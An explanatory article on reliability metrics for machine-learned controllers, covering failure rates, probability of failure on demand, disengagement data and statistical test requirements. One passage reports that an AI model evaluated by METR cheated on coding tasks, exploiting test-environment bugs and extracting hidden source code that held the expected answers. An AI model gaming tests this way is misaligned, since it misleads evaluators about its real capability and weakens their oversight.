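# Failure rates and failure-on-demand probabilities for machine-learned controllers, and whether they hold when behaviour changes

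## What the reliability metrics mean for a learned controller

A learned controller is a system that turns observations into actions using a rule, called a policy, that was learned at least partly from data. Examples include the driving software of a driverless taxi and a neural network that detects runway signs in an aircraft's camera images and warns the crew. Because errors by such a controller can injure people, its makers, buyers and regulators want to know how often it fails. Reliability engineers have long measured this with failure rates, mean times to failure and probabilities of failure on demand. They developed these metrics for physical equipment and later applied them to hand-written software. Whether last year's figure still describes this year's controller depends on exactly what the figure refers to.

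Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, follows the dependability standards, which define a reliable item as one that can keep doing its job over a stated period and in stated conditions without failing. Engineers usually measure it as failures per hour or per mile for controllers that operate continuously, and as the probability of failure on demand for those that act only when called on. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives collision avoidance as an example of continuous operation and a manual safety shutdown as an example of operation on demand. A driverless car can be treated either way, by counting its crashes per mile or per trip.

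### Failure rate and mean time to failure

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, given that the controller has worked up to now. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), an industry guide, illustrates this condition with human mortality. If a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 0.02, adding it up over seventy years gives 1.4, which cannot be a probability. The yearly chances can't be added this way because each applies only to people who are still alive when that year begins.

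When λ stays constant, the probability R(t) of getting through an exposure t without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−λt)

and the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average exposure before the first failure, is the area under that curve:

MTTF = ∫ R(t) dt = 1/λ, with the integral running from zero to infinity.

Lecture notes from Auburn University derive both from the assumption that failures form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a steady average rate. The exponential distribution is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate, according to *Exponential*, an entry in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, so the shortcut from λ to MTTF works only if the failure rate is constant. A controller that fails often in its first week and rarely afterwards can have the same MTTF as one that fails steadily for years, so a buyer can't distinguish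 them by MTTF alone.

People also misread an MTTF as a period of safe service. With a constant failure rate λ, about 63% of units fail before the MTTF, and half fail by 0.693/λ.

For safety functions, engineers often count only dangerous failures, leaving out those that bring a machine to a safe stop. The resulting measure is called the "probability of a dangerous failure per hour", or PFH. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university compendium (Lundteigen, 2026), also describes it as an average frequency of dangerous failures, which is a better description because a frequency, unlike a probability, can exceed one.

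### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is one occasion on which the controller must act correctly: a traffic scenario, a trip, a single image to classify. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the controller fails on a demand drawn at random from those it meets in use. For a fixed policy and a finite set of possible demands x,

pfd = Σ F(x) · P(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the controller fails on x and 0 if it does not, and P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x. Where demands vary continuously, as speeds and distances do, an integral over a probability density replaces the sum. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write that integral for driverless cars, with one fully specified traffic scenario as the demand.

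The distribution P is the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the controller is meant to work, such as "city streets, daylight, no snow". Zhao and colleagues treat an ODD as an operational profile without the probabilities, but some engineers expect the ODD itself to include the frequencies.

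Because the formula includes P, a pfd depends on the demands placed on the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose a driving policy's only mistake is to overlook pedestrians who step out against a low sun. If this situation makes up one demand in 100,000 in one city and one in 10,000 in another, the same policy has a pfd of 0.00001 in the first city and 0.0001 in the second. Zhao notes that two users can likewise run the same program and face different probabilities of failure.

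A neural network's generalisation error is its expected error on inputs it has not seen. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this error equals the probability of failure on demand (pfd) when each wrong answer counts as one and inputs are weighted by how often they occur in operation. A developer's test error therefore estimates the pfd only if the test set resembles actual use. The error rate on a test set of deliberately hard cases is not a pfd, though such a set may be excellent for finding faults.

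### Why a deterministic policy has a failure probability

A policy that no longer learns is usually a fixed function. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the example of an aircraft emergency braking system whose neural network detects No Entry signs during taxiing. The network gives the same answer, right or wrong, every time it receives the same image. Engineers call such wrong answers systematic failures, meaning that their cause lies in the design and they recur whenever the triggering condition does.

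Hardware also fails at random. A component can break under a load it carried the day before, and two components from one batch break at different times. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes how fatigue, corrosion and the degradation of materials raise the failure rate late in life. A frozen policy does not fail at random or wear out, so replacing it with a fresh copy achieves nothing. Running a second copy alongside it does not help in the way a second valve would, because both copies fail on the same input at the same moment.

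Zhao attributes the probability to two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody knows which demands the future will bring, and the assessor does not know which demands trigger a failure. P(x) expresses the uncertainty about future demands, which would remain even if the assessor had a complete list of the policy's failing inputs. Assessors have to estimate the pfd because they lack that list. If they knew both F and P, they could calculate it by addition. If the policy chooses its actions at random, as some do, F(x) becomes the probability of failing on x, a number between 0 and 1, and the formula stays the same.

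Safety standards mostly do not set probability targets for software, on the grounds that software fails systematically. Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines in civil aviation rely instead on the rigour of the development process. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* objects that systematic faults still add to the failure rate a system achieves. This objection is especially strong for learned components, in which some faults are likely to remain.

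The number of remaining faults, though, is a poor guide to how often the system fails. The classic evidence is Edward Adams's study of large IBM software products, which found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao puts their share at about a third of the faults observed, while Zhao and colleagues had earlier put it at over 60%. Whichever figure is right, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

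### The average pfd of IEC 61508 and the integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, and many industries derive their own standards from it. It uses an "average probability of failure on demand", or PFDavg, which is easy to confuse with the pfd defined above. PFDavg describes equipment that may have broken unnoticed while it waited. If A(t) is the probability that the equipment can function at time t, then over an interval of length τ

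PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫ (1 − A(t)) dt

which is the average unavailability. Hidden faults come to light at periodic proof tests. A fault that arises at some random moment between two tests leaves the equipment dead for half the interval on average, so for a single device PFDavg is roughly λT/2, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), that comes to about 0.0044. Testing twice a year halves it.

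Proof tests don't do the same for a policy's blind spot, however often they are run. A policy that fails to detect pedestrians against a low sun will pass every proof test that checks whether the computer is running, and will still miss pedestrians in that light afterwards. To distinguish the two quantities, the software figure is sometimes called the Bernoulli pfd in the literature, after the statistical model of repeated independent trials with a constant chance of failure.

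How closely the two measures are related is debatable. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety functions, presents a proof that they are unrelated. It reasons that software errors occur only at isolated moments of demand, which take up no time, so they contribute nothing to an average over time. The proof depends on counting failures by their duration. But the textbook definition quoted in the chapter covers an item unable to perform its function "if a demand should occur", and a policy with a blind spot arguably fits that wording whenever the demand falls inside the blind spot. The chapter's more useful idea is to treat the software as either ready, when each demand fails with probability p, or not ready, when every demand fails. If the system is unavailable for a fraction U of the time and demands arrive independently of the outages, a random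 demand goes unmet with probability U + (1 − U)p. With U at 0.0044 and p at 0.00001, nearly all the risk comes from the hardware. With the same U and a perception system whose p is 0.01, most of the risk would come from the software.

The standard grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), with level 4 the most demanding. The measure depends on how often the function has to act. Below one demand a year, on average, PFDavg applies; for more frequent demands and for continuous control, PFH does. Lundteigen gives these bands:

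| Level | PFDavg (less than one demand a year) | PFH, dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A protective function with a PFDavg of 0.005 falls in level 2. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the function fails to stop one every 200 years on average. Besides its band, each level carries requirements on hardware architecture, software development and working procedures. Lundteigen's reason for keeping both is that the calculated figures do not cover every type of failure. Analysts cannot always include systematic faults, for example.

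### From demands to operating hours

Take a controller that meets 20 demands an hour and has a pfd of 1 in 100,000. Its failure rate is

λ = 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002 failures per hour

and its MTTF is 1/0.0002, or 5,000 hours, about seven months of uninterrupted running. The chance of getting through the first 1,000 hours without a failure is exp(−0.2), or 82%. Half of all such controllers would have failed by about 3,470 hours.

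The controller in this example faces 20 demands an hour, so the hourly column of the table applies. If every failure is dangerous, its pfd of 0.00001 gives 0.0002 dangerous failures per hour, which is twenty times the upper limit for level 1. To reach even level 1, its pfd would have to be below one in two million. A reader could easily use the low-demand column by mistake and place the same controller at level 4.

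The conversion rests on two assumptions. The first is stationarity, which means that the probabilities governing demands and failures do not change over time. The second is that demands are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that their outcomes do not influence one another and that all carry the same chance of failure. Successive camera images violate independence because they show nearly the same scene. In Pai's braking system, the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If the network misses a sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the software fails to confirm the sign in about 1 in 20,000 sequences, well within the safety limit of 1 in 5,000. If the 12 images always succeeded or failed together, it would fail in 1 in 10 sequences. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the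 calculation only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on correlated data.

If failures cluster, the long-run average of 0.0002 failures per hour still holds, because it depends only on the average number of demands and their average chance of failure, but the survival formula and the MTTF no longer hold. For example, if failures came in tight runs of ten, the runs would arrive a tenth as often, and the average wait for the first failure would be nearer 50,000 hours than 5,000, even though the long-run number of failures would be the same.

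### What can change under the figure

Either of the two factors in the pfd formula can change while the published figure stays the same. The operational profile P(x) changes when a fleet enters a new city, winter comes, or customers find a new use for a robot. In the example, if low sun causes every failure and low-sun demands rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the MTTF drops from 5,000 hours to 500 with no change to the software. Pai suggests addressing this risk partly by tying each failure probability to the period over which engineers expect the inputs to remain stable.

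The policy changes when its developers retrain it or release an update, or when it keeps learning in use. This changes F(x), the record of which demands fail. Suppose an update fixes the low-sun error but introduces a new error on a type of demand that makes up one in 20,000 demands. The pfd is now 0.00005 and the MTTF is 1,000 hours. The old version's logs would show those same demands as successes.

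## Deciding what counts as a failure and as a demand

Before anyone can count successes and failures in a log, someone has to decide what counts as a failure and where one demand ends and the next begins. Both choices change the estimate, even when the vehicles, roads and software stay the same.

### Miles, trips, scenarios and classifications

A reliability target is meaningless without a stated unit, because the same failures give different figures depending on what they are counted against. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in 200,000 trips, at an average of 20 miles an hour, and crashes twice. It has 2 failures per million miles, or 1 per 100,000 trips. If an assessor divides the 50,000 hours of driving into ten-second scenarios, there are 18 million of them, and the failure probability is 1 in 9 million per scenario. If a safety monitor in each car classifies the situation ten times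 a second, and one wrong classification caused each crash, the probability is 1 in 900 million per classification. That is 9,000 times lower than the probability per trip, for the same two crashes.

Zhao and colleagues accept any unit of demand for which the assessor can defend the statistical assumptions, for example that trips are independent and have the same chance of failure. Miles are the easiest unit to count because companies already record them, but a mile of empty motorway at night counts as much as a mile past a school at closing time. Trips are closer to what a passenger wants to know about, and two separate trips are more plausibly independent than two neighbouring miles, but a trip with three errors counts the same as a trip with one. Scenarios let engineers test a particular situation on purpose, but real traffic doesn't divide neatly into them. An assessor has to decide, for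 example, whether a pedestrian stepping out while another car cuts in is one scenario or two. Single classifications provide many demands quickly and show which component went wrong, but most wrong classifications harm nobody, and neighbouring classifications are nearly copies of each other.

A failure rate per simulated run can be converted to a rate per mile, but the result applies to real roads only if the simulated driving resembles ordinary driving. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), a simulated car failed in roughly 1 in 10,000 runs. Each run lasted ten seconds at about 20 metres per second and so covered about 200 metres, which gives one failure in about 1,250 miles.

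### What counts as a failure

The definition of failure can change a result just as much. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found this in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as an agent on software tasks. METR expresses such results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

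The model cheated on some of them, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

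The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems right for a user who wants the job done as specified, because an agent that copies the answer has not written the program. But the rule depends on detection, and any cheating that METR missed was counted as success. Discarding the disputed runs removes long tasks more often than short ones, so it is not neutral.

Crashes are the least disputed failures of driverless cars, but also the rarest, so counting near misses gives an assessor more data. In a made-up example, Zhao and colleagues count 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a failure probability of 3.4%. Those scenarios would probably include no crashes.

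However, counting near misses requires a threshold. California's 2026 rules make companies report a braking event when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed an earlier threshold to exclude harmless manoeuvres, some of which show the car responding well. The department left out slower roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on fast ones. These reports would be a poor count of near misses with pedestrians, because they omit the slower streets where people walk and any case where the car didn't brake because it never detected the pedestrian.

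### Disengagements as a substitute for crashes

Test drivers take over from self-driving cars far more often than the cars crash, so counting take-overs as failures gives more data than counting crashes. Engineers call these take-overs disengagements, a term that also covers cases in which the car hands back control. Since 2014 California has required companies that test there to report disengagements. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) summarises the latest reports, which cover more than 9 million miles driven between December 2024 and November 2025.

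Researchers have used these reports as reliability data. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) uses the disengagement rate to represent the reliability of a car's AI system. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) converts Waymo's one disengagement per 60,000 miles into one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles. This implies between 12.5 and 50 disengagements per accident. An earlier study, reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found 178 disengagements per accident. At that ratio, Waymo's figure would mean one accident in nearly 11 million miles.

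No fixed ratio is likely to hold, because a disengagement can mean several things. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states that "the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator" and separates passive from active disengagements. In a passive disengagement, the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands control to the driver, so part of the safety system has worked. In an active one, the car detects nothing and the driver steps in, perhaps to prevent a crash and perhaps out of caution. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) adds planned disengagements. It also reports that the mix varies between samples, with people starting about half of the disengagements in a Waymo sample for 2014 to 2016 but a quarter in another study's sample.

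The driver's behaviour affects the count too. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, so the count can fall even if the software has not changed. The count also misses failures that another component corrected, and failures that nobody noticed because no crash followed. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that automatic disengagements fell over time while manual ones stayed frequent, and attributes this to people's lack of trust in the technology. The same pattern would appear if the remaining errors were increasingly ones the car could not detect.

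Companies may not have been counting the same events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes California's definition as covering only certain safety-relevant disengagements, but the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The department warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

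California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026 that replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A company now has to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. Manufacturers had argued for the change, and it should remove a good deal of noise from the data. It may also remove the type of failure most characteristic of a learned controller. Suppose a perception network overlooks a pedestrian while every component works as designed, and the test driver brakes in time. Whether the company reports the event depends on whether it regards an undetected mistake as a malfunction.

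### Judging a failure that someone prevented

When a driver or an automatic monitor intervenes and the car stops safely, the intervention may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in simulation. In its study of over 6.1 million miles of driving, Waymo simulated how the car would have continued if the trained operator had not taken over, and counted the event as a contact if the simulated car touched another road user. This links take-overs much more closely to crashes, but the result depends partly on how the simulation models other people's reactions.

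*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out a procedure for assessing a monitor that checks each manoeuvre proposed by the driving software and either allows it or intervenes. Each run of the monitor is one demand. Reviewers first set a rule, independent of the monitor's own score, for when it should intervene, for instance only if continuing would violate a stated safety condition. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and nothing else interfered, the reviewers apply the rule to what happened next. If it intervened, they use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and apply the rule to that.

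In one entry of Salako and Muhammad's synthetic log, the car is 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor intervenes, but the reconstruction shows that it didn't need to, so this is a false positive. Two entries later, the closing speed is the same and the distance is 20.9 metres. The monitor allows the manoeuvre when it should have intervened, which is a false negative. The distances differ by only 1.5 metres, so a small error in the reconstruction could change the first label from a false positive to a correct intervention. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such reconstructions depend on the model used to produce them, and their statistics don't account for labelling errors.

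### When records omit the type of failure

Many logs record that a monitor failed without saying how. Salako and Muhammad ask what this omission costs. They write P for the probability of a false positive on a random demand and Q for the probability of a false negative, so the probability of failure per classification is P + Q. Suppose that n classifications include k₁ false positives and k₂ false negatives. For particular values p and q of the two probabilities, the likelihood of that record is

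p^k₁ · q^k₂ · (1 − p − q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

An assessor who knows only the total number of failures, k, has to use

(p + q)^k · (1 − p − q)^(n − k)

The paper combines these likelihoods with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes a few justified prior beliefs and finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with them allows. One belief is 90% confidence that the monitor meets its development target, a failure probability of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per classification. The other is that the monitor is imperfect. A cautious assessor may claim only that the total, P + Q, cannot fall below some small floor. An assessor with more evidence may claim a separate floor for each type of error. The example uses 10⁻¹⁵ for both. Comparable classifiers, such as pedestrian detectors, have kept making errors in benchmark tests, which supports such floors.

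In the first scenario the monitor has not failed, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that its failure probability is below a chosen bound. Missing failure types do not affect the result here, because with no failures both formulas reduce to (1 − p − q)ⁿ and every assessor needs the same number of successes. For a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the paper's formula gives about 8 billion successes. One monitor running ten times a second would take 26 years to reach that number, and a thousand monitors would take under ten days.

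In the second scenario, the monitor reaches 95% confidence and then fails once. The table shows how many more successes are needed to return to 95% if the failure comes after about 900 billion successes.

| What the assessor believes | Failure type unknown | Failure type known |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total error has a floor | about 10¹⁰ | no number is enough |
| Each type of error has its own floor | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹³ |

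A thousand monitors running ten times a second would produce 10¹⁰ successes in twelve days and 10¹³ in about 32 years. The assessor with coarse records would accept the monitor again after twelve days. But the failure had a type, and an assessor with these beliefs who knew the type would have required far more evidence, whichever type it was.

Suppose the failure was a false positive. An assessor who has set a lower bound only on the total failure probability cannot rule out that a monitor meeting its target never makes false positives. If so, such a monitor could not have produced this failure, and the probability that the monitor meets its target drops to zero. Later successes can't raise it, because updating on them just multiplies zero.

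Setting a minimum probability for each type of failure makes a false positive possible for a good monitor, though it may still be extremely unlikely. In the worst case, a good monitor makes one false positive in 10¹⁵ classifications, while a monitor just outside the bound makes one in about 10¹⁰. A single false positive then shifts the odds against the monitor by a factor of roughly 110,000. If the assessor ignores the type of failure, the two monitors' total failure probabilities are 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and about 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the failure hardly changes the odds.

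Salako and Muhammad claim only that the assessor's evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that good monitors never raise false alarms. Still, whether recovery takes 10¹³ successes or is impossible depends on a floor too low for any practical test to check, so an assessor would have to argue for it from other evidence. The floor's exact value matters less. By the paper's formula, raising both floors a thousandfold to 10⁻¹² reduces the 10¹³ by only about 60%.

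CBI reports the worst case over every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only for a given set of evidence and a given statistical model. Dropping the failure types changes both, so the assessment can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad compare this with Peter Popov's finding that a CBI assessment that ignored a car's operating modes was not always more conservative than one that included them.

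Their remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Using the lowest is safe because, for any one prior, the confidence from coarse records is a weighted average of the confidences for these combinations, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. If only the total error has a floor, though, the lowest confidence is zero, so the remedy avoids overstating confidence but does not make up for the missing records.

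The reliability targets in the example are illustrative, and the paper does not convert failures per classification into crashes per mile. Its main results also assume that classifications are independent and that their probabilities don't change. In a separate calculation, Salako and Muhammad let the assessor doubt these assumptions. The assessor's confidence first rose as failure-free classifications accumulated, then fell towards zero. When easy conditions persist, a monitor can go a long time without an error even if its overall failure probability is above the bound.

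## Estimating failure probability from operation

Once an assessor has defined what counts as a demand and what counts as a failure, an operating record can be summarised as n demands and k failures. Dividing k by n gives an estimate of the pfd. For the controllers that matter most, k is often zero, and nobody would believe a pfd of zero. It is more useful to calculate an upper bound on the pfd from the record and state the level of confidence in that bound.

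### Tests without a failure

Suppose a controller has a pfd of p and the demands are independent. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p and through n demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a confidence level c, such as 95%, and keeps testing until a controller with a pfd of p would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

Taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

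n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 10,000 takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000, demands without a failure. At this confidence level, the number of demands is close to 3/pfd when the pfd is small, so a target ten times stricter takes a test about ten times as long. For the same 1 in 10,000 target, 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands and 50% confidence takes about 6,900.

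95% confidence means that a controller worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a controller that passes has a 95% chance of being better than the bound, because if every controller tested were worse than the bound, every one that passed would be too.

A controller that meets the bound can also fail the test. One with a pfd of 1 in 20,000, half the bound, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a controller needs a pfd of about 1 in 580,000, nearly 60 times lower than the bound its developer wants to claim.

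*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet, then 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Driverless fleets have driven much further since the report.

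Less driving is needed to estimate the rates of more frequent events. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that a self-driving car's rates are at least as low, the formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. But the formula assumes a perfect record, so it could not be used for Google's cars, which had already been in 11 crashes.

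### Tests with failures

When failures have occurred, the assessor can use the Poisson distribution, which gives the number of events in a fixed exposure if they happen independently at a constant rate λ. Over an exposure n the expected number is m = λn, and the probability of seeing k failures or fewer is

e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!)

The upper bound on λ is the value at which this probability falls to 1 − c. If c is 95%, a controller with a higher rate would produce this few failures less than 5% of the time. The table gives m for several values of k, and the miles a fleet would need to drive to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

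| Failures seen | m at 95% confidence | Miles needed for the human fatality rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.56 billion |

The upper bound is m divided by the exposure. A fleet that crashes twice in a million miles has an observed rate of 2 crashes per million miles and an upper bound of 6.3, about three times as high. With ten failures, the bound is only 1.7 times the observed rate. The assessor should fix the exposure in advance, because a company that extends its test after every failure until the bound meets the target will pass bad controllers more than 5% of the time.

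Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, or measuring their fatality rate precisely, takes far longer than ruling out a bad rate. If driverless cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet of a hundred cars 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles, with some 43 deaths, before the upper bound on its fatality rate could be expected to fall below the human rate.

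### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aviation sets a much stricter target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for a critical system in a civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this requirement as sensible because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can demonstrate such a rate for complex software before it enters service. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The argument has several premises, each of which rules out one way of getting the evidence.

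An assessor who only watches for failures has to wait about as long as the system takes to fail. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, which has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or over a million years. Ten thousand copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure, and one failure gives a very rough estimate of the failure probability.

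Better statistics don't shorten the wait. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a period t₀ without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the probability of surviving a further period t is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the observer has an even chance of seeing another failure-free period as long as the one just past. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion failure-free hours.

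Developers can also record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, using a software reliability growth model. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from another program to estimate when it would meet the aviation target. They estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

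Redundancy works well for hardware, but separately written programs do not fail independently. If they did, and three versions each failed once in a million executions, two of them would fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody. A pedestrian against a low sun, for example, is likely to be hard for any camera-based detector, whoever trained it. The assessor therefore has to measure how often versions fail together, which means waiting for events as rare as the system failures themselves. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the assessor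 might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

The remaining evidence is about how the developers worked. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, an observer with no other information should estimate the next one's probability of success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. Mathematical proofs of correctness can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Proofs are even less available for learned controllers. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers mostly cannot yet prove a learned component's design correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining all these kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

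The calculations of waiting time are hard to dispute, but the premises about redundancy and development methods are judgements about the evidence available in 1993, and better evidence could weaken them. Butler and Finelli also identify an exception, a system that receives one input a day in operation but can be tested at ten inputs a second. Engineers would need only 1.3 years of testing to see the failure they are waiting for. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems would qualify, since slower systems usually take longer to run each input and someone has to check whether each answer was right. An emergency shutdown function comes closer to qualifying than a driving policy, which acts continuously.

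Modest targets can also be demonstrated. UK nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume a pfd better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support that figure. Driverless cars are an intermediate case. At 25 miles an hour, the human fatality rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the aviation target. A large fleet in service can accumulate 275 million miles, but according to Kalra and Paddock, a company cannot do so before releasing the cars to the public.

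### Bayesian estimates with a Beta prior

The confidence levels so far use only the test record. Bayesian estimation also uses what the assessor believed beforehand. It treats the unknown pfd as a quantity with a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. For demands that either succeed or fail, a common choice of prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

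p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

After k failures in n demands, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n). The update adds the failures to a and the successes to b, so a acts like a number of failures the assessor has already seen, and b like a number of successes.

The posterior gives the probability that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. Most people wrongly interpret a classical confidence level as this probability. Calculating the posterior requires choosing a and b, however. Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. The table shows how many failure-free demands are needed under each of four priors for a 95% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000.

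| Prior | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | about 30,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | about 19,200 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | about 5,800 |
| Beta(1, 20,000) | about 10,000 |

An assessor could defend any of the top three priors as a statement of ignorance, yet their results differ by a factor of five. The uniform prior agrees with the classical formula to within one demand. Using the last prior amounts to claiming 20,000 successes before the test begins.

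The prior matters most when the record contains no failures, which is the result developers hope for. Its influence shrinks as failures accumulate. If the controller fails ten times, the total number of demands required is about 170,000 with the uniform prior and about 163,000 with the Jeffreys prior, a difference of only 4%.

Littlewood and Strigini show how strongly a prior can affect a reliability estimate. They consider an observer who sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million. Using the equivalent prior for failure rates, they calculate what the observer must have believed before the test. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave the software a 46% chance of running for a million hours, so the test raised that figure by only four percentage points.

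### Conservative Bayesian inference

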